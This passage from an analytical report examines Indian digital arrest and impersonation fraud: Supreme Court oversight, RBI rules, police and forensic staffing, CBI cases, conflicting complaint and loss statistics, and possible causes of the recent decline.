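The Supreme Court has doubted the RBI's willingness to use these powers. Roy reports in *Supreme Court to vet RBI’s digital fraud regulations before notification* that, at the hearing on 29 October, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked whether the planned regulations had "sufficient teeth" and accused the RBI of "soft-pedalling" by consulting banks when the Court wanted action against them. On 30 November the Court asked the RBI to consider adding velocity checks, which flag accounts that make or receive many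 payments in quick succession.

The government is also studying a compensation scheme that would let victims claim from banks, phone companies and online platforms, according to Bar and Bench. This could do more than fines to make them enforce their own checks. At present, a phone company loses nothing when a fraudster uses a SIM card that its agent sold in a farmer's name.

### From complaint to conviction

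The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), which compiles police statistics, counted 86,420 cybercrime cases in 2023, about 69% of them involving fraud. The national reporting portal received about 1.6 million complaints that year, so the police registered roughly one case for every 18 complaints. The rate was lower in earlier figures from the home minister, Amit Shah, who said in March 2023 that more than 2 million complaints on the portal had led to 40,000 registered cases (FIRs), or about one for every 50.

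Many complaints involve small sums, and one FIR can cover several victims. A bank can also hold stolen money without an FIR, so a complaint that never becomes a case may still help the victim. But without an FIR, nobody is likely to look for the fraudster.

The share of complaints that police register as cases depends heavily on the state. Karnataka and Telangana, with less than a tenth of India's population, registered 46% of the country's cybercrime cases in 2023. Both have large technology industries and well-off targets, but nearly half of India's cybercrime is unlikely to happen there. Police in these states probably register complaints that officers elsewhere leave on the portal.

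Few registered cases reach a verdict. In recent NCRB reports, the police brought charges in roughly a third of the cybercrime cases they finished investigating, and many other cases were still open at the end of the year. Convictions have ranged from a few hundred to a little over a thousand a year. Even the higher figure is about one conviction for every 80 cases registered in 2023. This ratio slightly understates how often cases end in conviction, because convictions mostly concern cases from earlier years, when fewer were registered. The NCRB's published conviction rate covers only completed trials, so it can look respectable while most cases are still pending.

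In July 2026 the Chief Justice suggested making digital arrest a separate offence with harsher punishment. Attorney General R. Venkataramani replied that existing law already covered it, while Solicitor General Tushar Mehta said a forthcoming draft bill might deal with both digital arrests and deepfakes, according to The Pioneer's *SC asks Union Gov to consider defining digital arrest in criminal law* (2026). No text of the bill had appeared by early December.

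A separate offence would at least let the NCRB count digital arrests, which it can't do from charges of cheating or personation. Longer sentences would probably deter few people while so few cases end in a conviction.

### Inspectors and laboratories

Only an officer of inspector rank or above may investigate an offence under the IT Act, including section 66D, the usual charge for online impersonation. Sub-inspectors can investigate cheating under the general criminal code, but not if the case also includes section 66D. A station may have only one inspector, who also handles burglaries, assaults and crowd control.

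The India Justice Report 2025, a civil-society ranking of the states, found that about a fifth of constable posts and more than a quarter of officer posts were vacant in January 2023. These figures cover the police as a whole, and nobody appears to publish separate ones for cybercrime units, which also lose trained officers through routine transfers.

Forensic laboratories are even more short-staffed. Surveys in recent years have found 40% to 50% of their posts vacant. There seems to be no national count of phones and laptops waiting to be examined. The wait matters most in deepfake cases, because the proof that a suspect made a fake is often on his own device, as it was in the Rashmika Mandanna case.

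The new code of criminal procedure will add to the forensic workload. It requires a forensic expert to visit the scene of any offence punishable with seven years or more in prison, which includes cheating a victim out of property, an offence that carries up to seven years. States have until 2029 to bring this in. In 2024 the central government approved a scheme of about Rs 2,250 crore for new laboratories and forensic university campuses, but the extra graduates will not be examining phones for years.

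### What the Supreme Court heard in August

The Court has become the main overseer of the fraud system. Since late 2025 it has made ministries and regulators report on digital arrests every few months. The fourth status report, dated 3 August 2026, allows a comparison of how fast different measures have spread:

| Measure | Adoption by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refund module | All 36 states and union territories; 57 banks |
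| Grievance module for people whose accounts are on hold | 123,590 branches of 69 banks |
| e-Zero FIR | 19 states |
| State cybercrime coordination centres | 14 states |

The two online modules, which the Home Ministry runs centrally, have the widest coverage. A coordination centre takes more effort, because a state has to create and staff an office. It is meant to do for a state what I4C does for the country, including giving police from elsewhere one place to send requests. Without one, an officer from Kerala who needs a suspect's address in Gujarat has to find the right local station himself.

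The Court called the progress "appreciable" but wanted wider adoption and faster handling of cases, according to SCC Online. The Court gave the remaining states four weeks to set up their centres. Later press accounts of the status reports do not say how many did.

### The CBI's ten cases

By August the CBI had registered ten digital arrest cases and several connected ones. A week earlier, Venkataramani had told the Court that the agency was investigating around 20 "digital fraud" cases with losses of Rs 10 crore or more. He was probably counting other kinds of fraud too.

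In one of the ten cases, central investigators linked 238 victims to 67 accounts that had received their money directly, found transactions of about Rs 80 crore, and searched 93 places in 16 states. The average loss was about Rs 34 lakh, far below the CBI's threshold of Rs 10 crore, so most of these victims could not have got a CBI investigation on their own. State police might have handled the case as dozens of separate files.

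In September the agency searched 89 places in 20 states over three cases and arrested three people, according to Free Press Journal. Later that month it arrested two main suspects in a fraud that cost a victim in Gujarat Rs 11.4 crore, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

The CBI's ten cases cover a small part of India's digital arrest fraud. Victims filed more than 21,900 complaints between January and August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). If every CBI case had 238 victims, as one did, the ten would cover about 2,400 people, or one complaint in nine from those eight months alone.

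The CBI could not take on many more of these cases without more staff. In recent years more than a fifth of its roughly 7,300 posts have been vacant. In October 2025 the Court asked whether the agency had the people and technical resources for these cases, according to Outlook Money (2025).

### Account holders at home

Police usually start with the bank account that received the money, so they tend to arrest its owner first. Some owners knowingly rent out their accounts, while others say they were deceived. In October 2026, two people accused in several states asked the Supreme Court to combine the cases against them. They said fraudsters had used their company's account without their knowledge and that they had complained to the police themselves.

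The Court refused. Roy reports in *Digital arrest scamsters must be dealt with ruthlessly* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi said investigations should take place where the victims are, and asked whether the Court should drag victims from across the country to Delhi for the convenience of the accused. This means an elderly victim in Kerala doesn't have to travel, but several police forces may question the same account holder and request the same bank records, which wastes the time of scarce investigators. Sharing the evidence through I4C's Samanvaya database would avoid some of the duplication without moving the cases.

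The Chief Justice went further, saying in court, though not in an order, that if the law allowed any punishment of such people before trial, it should be used. That is worrying in a system that has frozen the accounts of architects and gold traders.

In the best-known conviction, a court in Kalyani, West Bengal, sentenced nine people to life imprisonment in July 2025 over a digital arrest scam that cost a retired scientist about Rs 1 crore. The press reported it as India's first conviction for this scam. It came less than a year after the complaint, which shows how fast police and courts can move when they give a case priority. Police traced the calls to Cambodia, but all nine people convicted had been arrested in India.

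### Evidence and suspects abroad

Investigators usually need a formal request to get a foreign court to release evidence and an Indian court to accept it. An Indian court or the Home Ministry sends the request to the other government, which passes it to its own police or courts. India signed treaties for such requests with Myanmar in 2010 and Cambodia in 2018, so it has a legal channel to both. But armed groups control much of the Myanmar border area where the compounds stand, so a request to the government there may not reach anyone who can act on it.

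Requests to other countries are slow even when their governments cooperate. More than 500 requests from the CBI and the Enforcement Directorate were pending abroad at the end of 2024, according to the Central Vigilance Commission, the central anti-corruption body. A gang can replace its phones, accounts and premises many times before an answer arrives.

American companies hold much of the evidence. They can give Indian police basic account details on request, but American law generally stops them from handing over message contents without an order from an American court. A court order would add little for WhatsApp messages, because the company cannot read them.

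Repatriation has gone faster than prosecution. After Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, in October 2025, India flew home several hundred more citizens, bringing that year's total from Myanmar to about 1,500. The returnees can identify recruiters and describe how the compounds work, but many knew their bosses only by nicknames.

Investigators sometimes identify organisers. In December 2025 the CBI charged 17 people, including four Chinese nationals, and 58 companies over a network of fake loans, investments and jobs that had moved more than Rs 1,000 crore. To try the four Chinese nationals in person, India would need another country to arrest them and hand them over, and it has no extradition treaty with China.

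### Training, tools and new units

The government can point to improvements since 2020. I4C runs online courses and plans to give longer training to 5,000 specialists, called cyber commandos, over five years. The Home Ministry has helped 33 states and union territories open laboratories that also train police. Its national cyber forensic laboratory had assisted in nearly 12,000 cases by early 2025. Telangana has set up a statewide specialist unit, the Cyber Security Bureau.

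Sharing data through Samanvaya has probably helped the police more than training has, but most published figures count courses, laboratories and searches. The Home Ministry could show whether these have helped by publishing, for each state, how many portal complaints became FIRs, how many FIRs led to charges and how long the police took.

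## Has impersonation fraud fallen, and did the measures cause it?

Complaints about digital arrests have fallen sharply since 2024. The money lost to these scams has fallen less, and total losses to online fraud have hardly changed. Nobody has shown which measure, if any, caused the decline in complaints. Part of it may come from changes in how officials sort complaints. There is also no separate official figure for AI impersonation fraud.

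### The count given to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 I4C told the Supreme Court that the national portal had received 123,672 complaints about digital arrests in 2024, 58,239 in 2025 (58,249 according to Bar and Bench) and 16,377 in the first half of 2026, according to SCC Online. The judges called the trend "certainly encouraging" but wanted monitoring to continue, according to IANS's *SC issues fresh directions to strengthen fight against digital arrest scams* (2026). By the end of August, complaints for 2026 had passed 21,900, with losses of Rs 647 crore, according to Hindustan Times.

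Figures for earlier years come from an answer that the Ministry of Home Affairs gave Parliament in March 2025. Reports of the hearing don't give the amount lost in 2025, but it can be estimated from other figures. Kuvera's *What is Digital Arrest Scam*, a guide from an investment app, puts the total from 2022 to May 2026 at 297,727 complaints and Rs 4,057.7 crore. Subtracting the ministry's figures for 2022 to 2024 and Kuvera's own for January to May 2026 leaves 58,239 complaints and about Rs 1,211 crore for 2025. A company's blog is a weak source, but the complaint count exactly matches SCC Online's, which suggests that Kuvera used the official series.

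| Period | Complaints | Complaints a month | Reported loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 3,300 | Rs 91 crore | Rs 23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 5,100 | Rs 339 crore | Rs 56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 10,300 | Rs 1,936 crore | Rs 1.6 lakh |
| 2025 | 58,239 | 4,900 | About Rs 1,211 crore, by subtraction | Rs 2.1 lakh |
| January to August 2026 | About 21,900 | 2,700 | Rs 647 crore | Rs 3 lakh |

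Between 2024 and the first eight months of 2026, complaints per month fell by 73% and losses per month by 50%. Victims filed about 5,500 complaints in July and August 2026, slightly more per month than in the first half of the year, so the fall in complaints may have stopped.

### Conflicting totals for 2025

ThePrint's *After 465% spike in 2024* (2026) used I4C data that give a much lower figure for 2025: 17,264 cases involving Rs 644 crore. That would mean cases fell by 86% in a year. But the ministry had already told Parliament of 17,718 incidents in January and February 2025 alone, so the two figures can't cover the same category.

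I4C may have narrowed the definition. The ministry's answer to Parliament covered "digital arrest scams and related cyber crimes", and nobody has said publicly what "related" includes. If the later count left out the related crimes, it would have excluded many small cases. The average loss was higher in ThePrint's data (Rs 3.7 lakh) than in the ministry's figures for January and February (Rs 1.2 lakh), which fits this explanation. ThePrint's 86% fall would then be exaggerated, because it compares a narrow count with a broad one.

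The Rs 644 crore may also cover only part of the year. In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard that victims had lost over Rs 3,000 crore, according to The Pioneer's *SC raises alarm on digital arrests frauds* (2025). The ministry's loss figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to Rs 2,366 crore, and adding the Rs 644 crore gives Rs 3,010 crore. A count that stopped in the autumn would explain the amount, but not why it includes fewer cases than the count for the first two months. Both explanations may be right, or someone may have copied a number wrongly.

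A third set of figures would mean that digital arrests had not fallen at all. ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026) reports that they made up 9% of the money lost to cyber fraud in 2025 and 6% of cases, which works out to about Rs 2,000 crore and 169,000 cases. These percentages may cover a wider category, or only part of the complaints.

The Court's series seems the most reliable of the three, because it continues the numbers given to Parliament. It also roughly fits a statement by the National Human Rights Commission, a statutory body. *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the commission's chairperson attributed nearly 8% of that sum, or about Rs 4,200 crore, to digital arrests. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Flags ₹52,000 Crore Digital Arrest Fraud Crisis* (2026) presented the whole sum as digital arrest losses, which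 overstates them about twelvefold.

The 2024 peak is uncertain too. Indian Masterminds, a news site on the civil services, cites an I4C estimate of 92,323 cases and about Rs 2,140 crore for that year, which is fewer cases but more money than in the figures given to Parliament. I4C had earlier put digital arrest losses for January to April 2024 at Rs 120 crore, or Rs 30 crore a month. Losses would have had to average Rs 227 crore a month for the rest of the year to reach the annual total of Rs 1,936 crore.

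The scam grew quickly in 2024, but a sevenfold jump within the year looks too large to be growth alone. The phrase "digital arrest" became widely known that autumn, when Modi spoke about it on the radio. Victims and helpline operators may have started using it for any threatening call from a fake official. If they later used the phrase less, digital arrest complaints would fall even with the same number of such calls.

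### Fewer complaints, larger losses

The average loss per complaint has nearly doubled since 2024. Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026), a guide on a financial-crime blog, found that it rose nearly sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, and concluded that gangs were increasingly targeting wealthy people. That could explain the rise, but the average would also go up if warnings mainly prevented small losses.

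Suppose 100 people lose Rs 1 lakh each and ten lose Rs 20 lakh each, for a total of Rs 3 crore. A radio campaign then teaches half of the first group to hang up, but the second group, who are alone and terrified, still pay. Complaints fall by 45% and losses by only 17%, so the average loss rises from Rs 2.7 lakh to Rs 4.2 lakh even though the gangs have not changed their targets.

Karnataka is the clearest example of complaints falling much more than losses. Digital arrest cases in the state fell 69%, from 1,129 in 2024 to 345 in 2025, but losses barely changed, from Rs 219 crore to Rs 215 crore, according to Deccan Herald (2026). The average loss per case rose from Rs 19.4 lakh to Rs 62.4 lakh. Senior police officers in Karnataka said scammers were concentrating on older people and citing recent bomb blasts and drug seizures to make their threats believable.

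Karnataka's average loss in 2025 was about 30 times the national average. The state's figures probably cover cases that police registered, which tend to be serious, while the national series covers every complaint on the portal. This suggests that the national fall was mostly in smaller frauds. In January and February 2026, Karnataka recorded 25 cases and losses of Rs 11.57 crore, well below the previous year's monthly losses. Two months are too few to show a trend, because a single case can distort the figures. One digital arrest in Maharashtra cost Rs 58.13 crore, about as much as 3,700 average complaints in 2024.

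National data on age offer some support for the police's view. *Cyber Fraud* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says that 103,488 older people complained of financial cyber fraud of all kinds in 2025 and reported losses of Rs 4,005 crore. They filed about 4% of the complaints but suffered 18% of the losses, an average of Rs 3.9 lakh each. Women filed 463,114 complaints and lost Rs 3,765 crore, or about Rs 81,000 each. The Home Ministry's combined total for the two groups presumably counts older women twice.

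Sharma reports the human rights commission's figure of more than 3,000 digital arrest frauds against older people in 2025, which would be only about one in twenty complaints. Older people may lose most of the money in these scams but be a minority of the victims.

### Losses to all online fraud

Digital arrests are a small part of online fraud. The annual totals below come from Millennium Post, a Delhi newspaper. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from *Cyber fraud complaints cross 12.7 lakh in six months* (2026), the study site Ease My Prep's summary of an Indian Express report.

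| Period | Fraud complaints | Reported loss | Share of loss from digital arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 262,000 | Rs 551 crore | Not known |
| 2022 | 694,000 | Rs 2,290 crore | 4% |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | Rs 7,465 crore | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,918,000 | Rs 22,848 crore | 8% |
| 2025 | 2,402,000 | Rs 22,495 crore | 5% |
| January to June 2026 | 1,271,000 | Rs 10,178 crore | Not known |

ThePrint gives almost the same loss for 2024, Rs 22,845 crore. The New Indian Express' *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020* (2026) reports that most of the losses since 2020 came in 2024 and 2025.

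Losses stopped growing in 2025, after tripling in 2024, and may now be falling. In the first half of 2026 they ran about 10% below the 2025 rate, although complaints rose by 6%. Police in Maharashtra, the state with the largest losses, also report a fall of 10% to 15% this year (Kuchik, 2026, *Maharashtra Cyber Receives Up To 10,000 Complaints Daily*). The fall may shrink as late complaints arrive. Officials seem to revise totals upwards, since the six-year total that the human rights commission cited in June is smaller than the sum of the annual figures for 2021 to 2025.

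Investment scams accounted for 76% of the money lost in 2025, according to ThePrint, which attributes them to the promise of quick returns. They include fake trading schemes, some advertised with deepfaked celebrities. Sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim, made up 19% of cases but only 4% of losses.

Whether other online frauds took more money in 2025 depends on which of the three totals for digital arrests is used. In the Court's series, digital arrest losses fell by about Rs 725 crore while all losses fell by Rs 350 crore, so other frauds must have taken about Rs 375 crore more. By ThePrint's lower figure, other frauds took about Rs 940 crore more. By ThePrint's 9% share, other frauds took less and digital arrests took slightly more.

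Bank data are of little help here. Kashmir Life's *Digital Payment Frauds Touch Rs 4,457 Cr In 11 Years, Govt Says* gives a total for 2015–16 to 2025–26 that is only a fifth of what victims reported to the portal in 2025 alone. Banks presumably leave out many payments that customers approved themselves, as victims do in most impersonation fraud.

### No count of fraud that uses AI

None of the official series counts AI-enabled fraud separately. The portal sorts complaints into crimes against women and children, financial fraud and other cybercrime, according to IndiaSpend. The NCRB's police statistics have no category for digital arrests. Tiruchi Siva, a member of the Rajya Sabha, raised this in a question reproduced in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Rise in Instances of Cyber Arrest Scams* (2025), and asked whether the ministry would set up a way to track digital arrests.

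A cloned-voice call like the one to P. S. Radhakrishnan would be counted as one of about 2.4 million fraud complaints in 2025, so a doubling of such calls that year would not be visible in the published totals.

UPI fraud figures are perhaps the closest we have to a separate check on small frauds like the one against Radhakrishnan, who paid through Google Pay. According to a reply published by the Parliament of India, UPI fraud fell slightly, from Rs 1,087 crore in 2023–24 to Rs 981 crore in 2024–25. It then reached Rs 805 crore in the eight months to November 2025, a monthly rate 23% higher than in 2024–25. Most of this fraud probably did not involve AI, and the average incident cost only about Rs 7,600. Victims of digital arrests often pay much larger sums by bank transfer, so these figures are a poor measure of their losses.

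### Money held and money returned

The share of stolen money that banks hold rose from 6% in 2021 to 19% by early 2026, according to ThePrint. Ease My Prep says that in the first half of 2026 banks held Rs 2,969 crore of the Rs 10,178 crore reported lost, or 29%.

Official totals support the higher figure. The government told Parliament that the system had held Rs 8,189 crore by the end of 2025 (NDTV, *Rs 8,189 Crore Saved From Being Stolen In Cyber Frauds*). *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026) reports a total of about Rs 11,000 crore by July 2026. The difference of about Rs 2,800 crore is close to Ease My Prep's half-year figure. The same method gives about Rs 3,800 crore for March to December 2025, roughly a fifth of that period's losses.

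This improvement is easier to credit to a measure than any fall in complaints, because a bank that holds money directly stops a gang from withdrawing it. Officials describe the held money as "saved", but most of it has not gone back to victims. By August 2026, the new refund module had returned Rs 18.05 crore, equal to 0.6% of what banks held in the first half of the year alone.

The module is new, and the total probably leaves out refunds that courts ordered separately, such as S. P. Oswal's. Kashmir Life notes that when a member of the Lok Sabha asked in August 2026 how much money victims had recovered, the government's answer included no table of refunds.

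The government also credits its registry of suspects with stopping fraud before the money moves. Banks using it had declined transactions worth Rs 9,055 crore by the end of 2025 (Sharma, 2026, *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025*). This is more than the banks had held in five years, but it is a poor measure of fraud prevented, because a gang may try the same payment several times or send it through another account, and some of the declined payments may have been genuine.

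### What could have caused the fall

The number of digital arrest complaints depends on how many calls the gangs make, how many people pay, and how many victims report the crime under that name. Anything that affected one of these could change the total, and several things changed at about the same time.

**Awareness campaigns** should reduce the number of people who pay. A senior Home Ministry official, speaking anonymously to ThePrint, credited them with the decline. Modi's broadcast was on 27 October 2024, and that winter the government also paid for newspaper advertisements and Delhi metro announcements, while phone companies played subscribers a recorded warning seven or eight times a day. The timing fits this explanation, since complaints were already down to about 8,900 a month in January and February 2025. The pattern of losses also fits if the campaign mostly reached people who would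 have lost small sums.

Karnataka investigators told Deccan Herald that the campaigns had largely stopped by mid-2025 and that fraudsters had benefited, but national complaints kept falling for at least another six months. The campaigns may still have contributed if people remembered the warning, but the official who credited them works for the ministry that ran them.

Blocking should reduce the number of calls. India began using a system to stop foreign calls with faked Indian numbers in October 2024, the same month as Modi's broadcast. By March 2025, I4C had also blocked 83,668 WhatsApp accounts and 3,962 Skype accounts used for digital arrests. The government had blocked 942,000 SIM cards linked to cyber fraud by October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025), and more than 1.2 million by the end of that year.

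Gangs can replace a blocked SIM or move to another service. In June 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India said that most digital arrest frauds had shifted to apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, according to Sharma. Blocking may still have made the gangs' calls more expensive or less convincing.

**Raids abroad** may also have reduced complaints. After the crackdown on compounds in Myanmar early in 2025, complaints averaged about 4,100 a month from March to December, less than half the rate of the first two months. But the monthly figures can't separate the effect of the raids from that of the campaigns still running that spring. Arrests by Indian investigators probably mattered less. ThePrint judged that they had little impact, because catching a few agents and mule account holders does little harm to industrial-scale compounds abroad.

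The CBI's cases and the Supreme Court's orders can't explain the 2025 decline, because the Court took up the subject only in October and the CBI took the lead in December. The new refund procedure, WhatsApp's mass bans and the RBI's rules came even later. Some of these may have helped in 2026.

**Displacement** would reduce digital arrests without reducing fraud. A caller in a scam compound can stop posing as a police officer and sell a fake trading scheme instead. The rise in other losses in the Court's series is consistent with this, but it is small compared with the Rs 17,000 crore lost to investment scams in 2025, and ThePrint gives no comparable share for 2024. Only records from the gangs, or accounts from people who escaped, could show that the same callers had switched.

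**Reporting changes** could lower the number of recorded cases without any fall in fraud. Victims don't seem to have stopped using the portal, since total cybercrime complaints rose by 24% in 2025 while those about digital arrests fell by 53%. The fall could still reflect a change in how operators sort complaints, for the reasons already given.

Police records are a worse guide. ThePrint reports that FIRs fell from 66,370 to 55,484 in 2025 even as complaints rose. Ministry sources attributed the fall to banks and police blocking money before complaints became FIRs. But blocking money doesn't catch the fraudster, and banks blocked only about a fifth of the money lost. The fall could just as easily mean that police registered fewer of the complaints they received.

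Digital arrests have probably declined, since both complaints and losses fell while other complaints rose. Awareness campaigns and call blocking are the most likely to have started the decline, because both began before it. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

### How to find out

The first step would be to find out whether the category changed. I4C could draw 10,000 fraud complaints at random from each year since 2023 and have readers who don't know the dates apply one written definition of a digital arrest to the victims' descriptions. If the official counts are right, the readers should find about 645 digital arrests in the 2024 sample and about 240 in the 2025 sample. Chance would move either number by only about 25. The readers could also record whether the victim described a cloned voice or a fake face, which would give India its first estimate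 of AI impersonation fraud, though a rough one.

A household survey could separate attempted fraud from successful fraud by asking how many people had received a call from a fake officer and how many had recognised it as fake. Awareness would look like the better explanation if calls stayed as common but more people hung up, while blocking or the raids would look like the better explanation if calls became rarer. Measuring losses would require an enormous survey, because a sample of 100,000 adults would contain only about six people who complained of a digital arrest in 2025.

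Phone companies could test whether the recorded warning works by playing it to a randomly chosen half of their subscribers for three months. If the warning had no effect, each half would file about 4,100 complaints at the current rate. If it prevented one in ten, the half that heard it would file about 410 fewer, more than four times the difference chance would normally produce. Withholding a useful warning from half the country would be hard to defend if everyone were hearing it now. But if Karnataka's investigators are right that the campaign has stopped, the test would give the warning to people who don't get it now.

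The RBI lets banks adopt the rules on suspected mule money before July 2027, so researchers could compare how losses change at banks that start early and at banks that wait. They would need to compare each bank with its own past record, because the banks that start early may already be better at stopping fraud. The study of Britain's refund rule had no such comparison.

Comparing states would work less well for testing whether the measures prevent fraud. Some states have the e-Zero FIR or a coordination centre and others don't, but a caller in Cambodia can ring a victim in any of them. Comparing states is better suited to testing whether the measures speed up investigations and refunds. If the status reports to the Supreme Court also gave weekly complaint counts, with one fixed definition, outsiders could compare the timing of the fall with the dates of the raids and campaigns.
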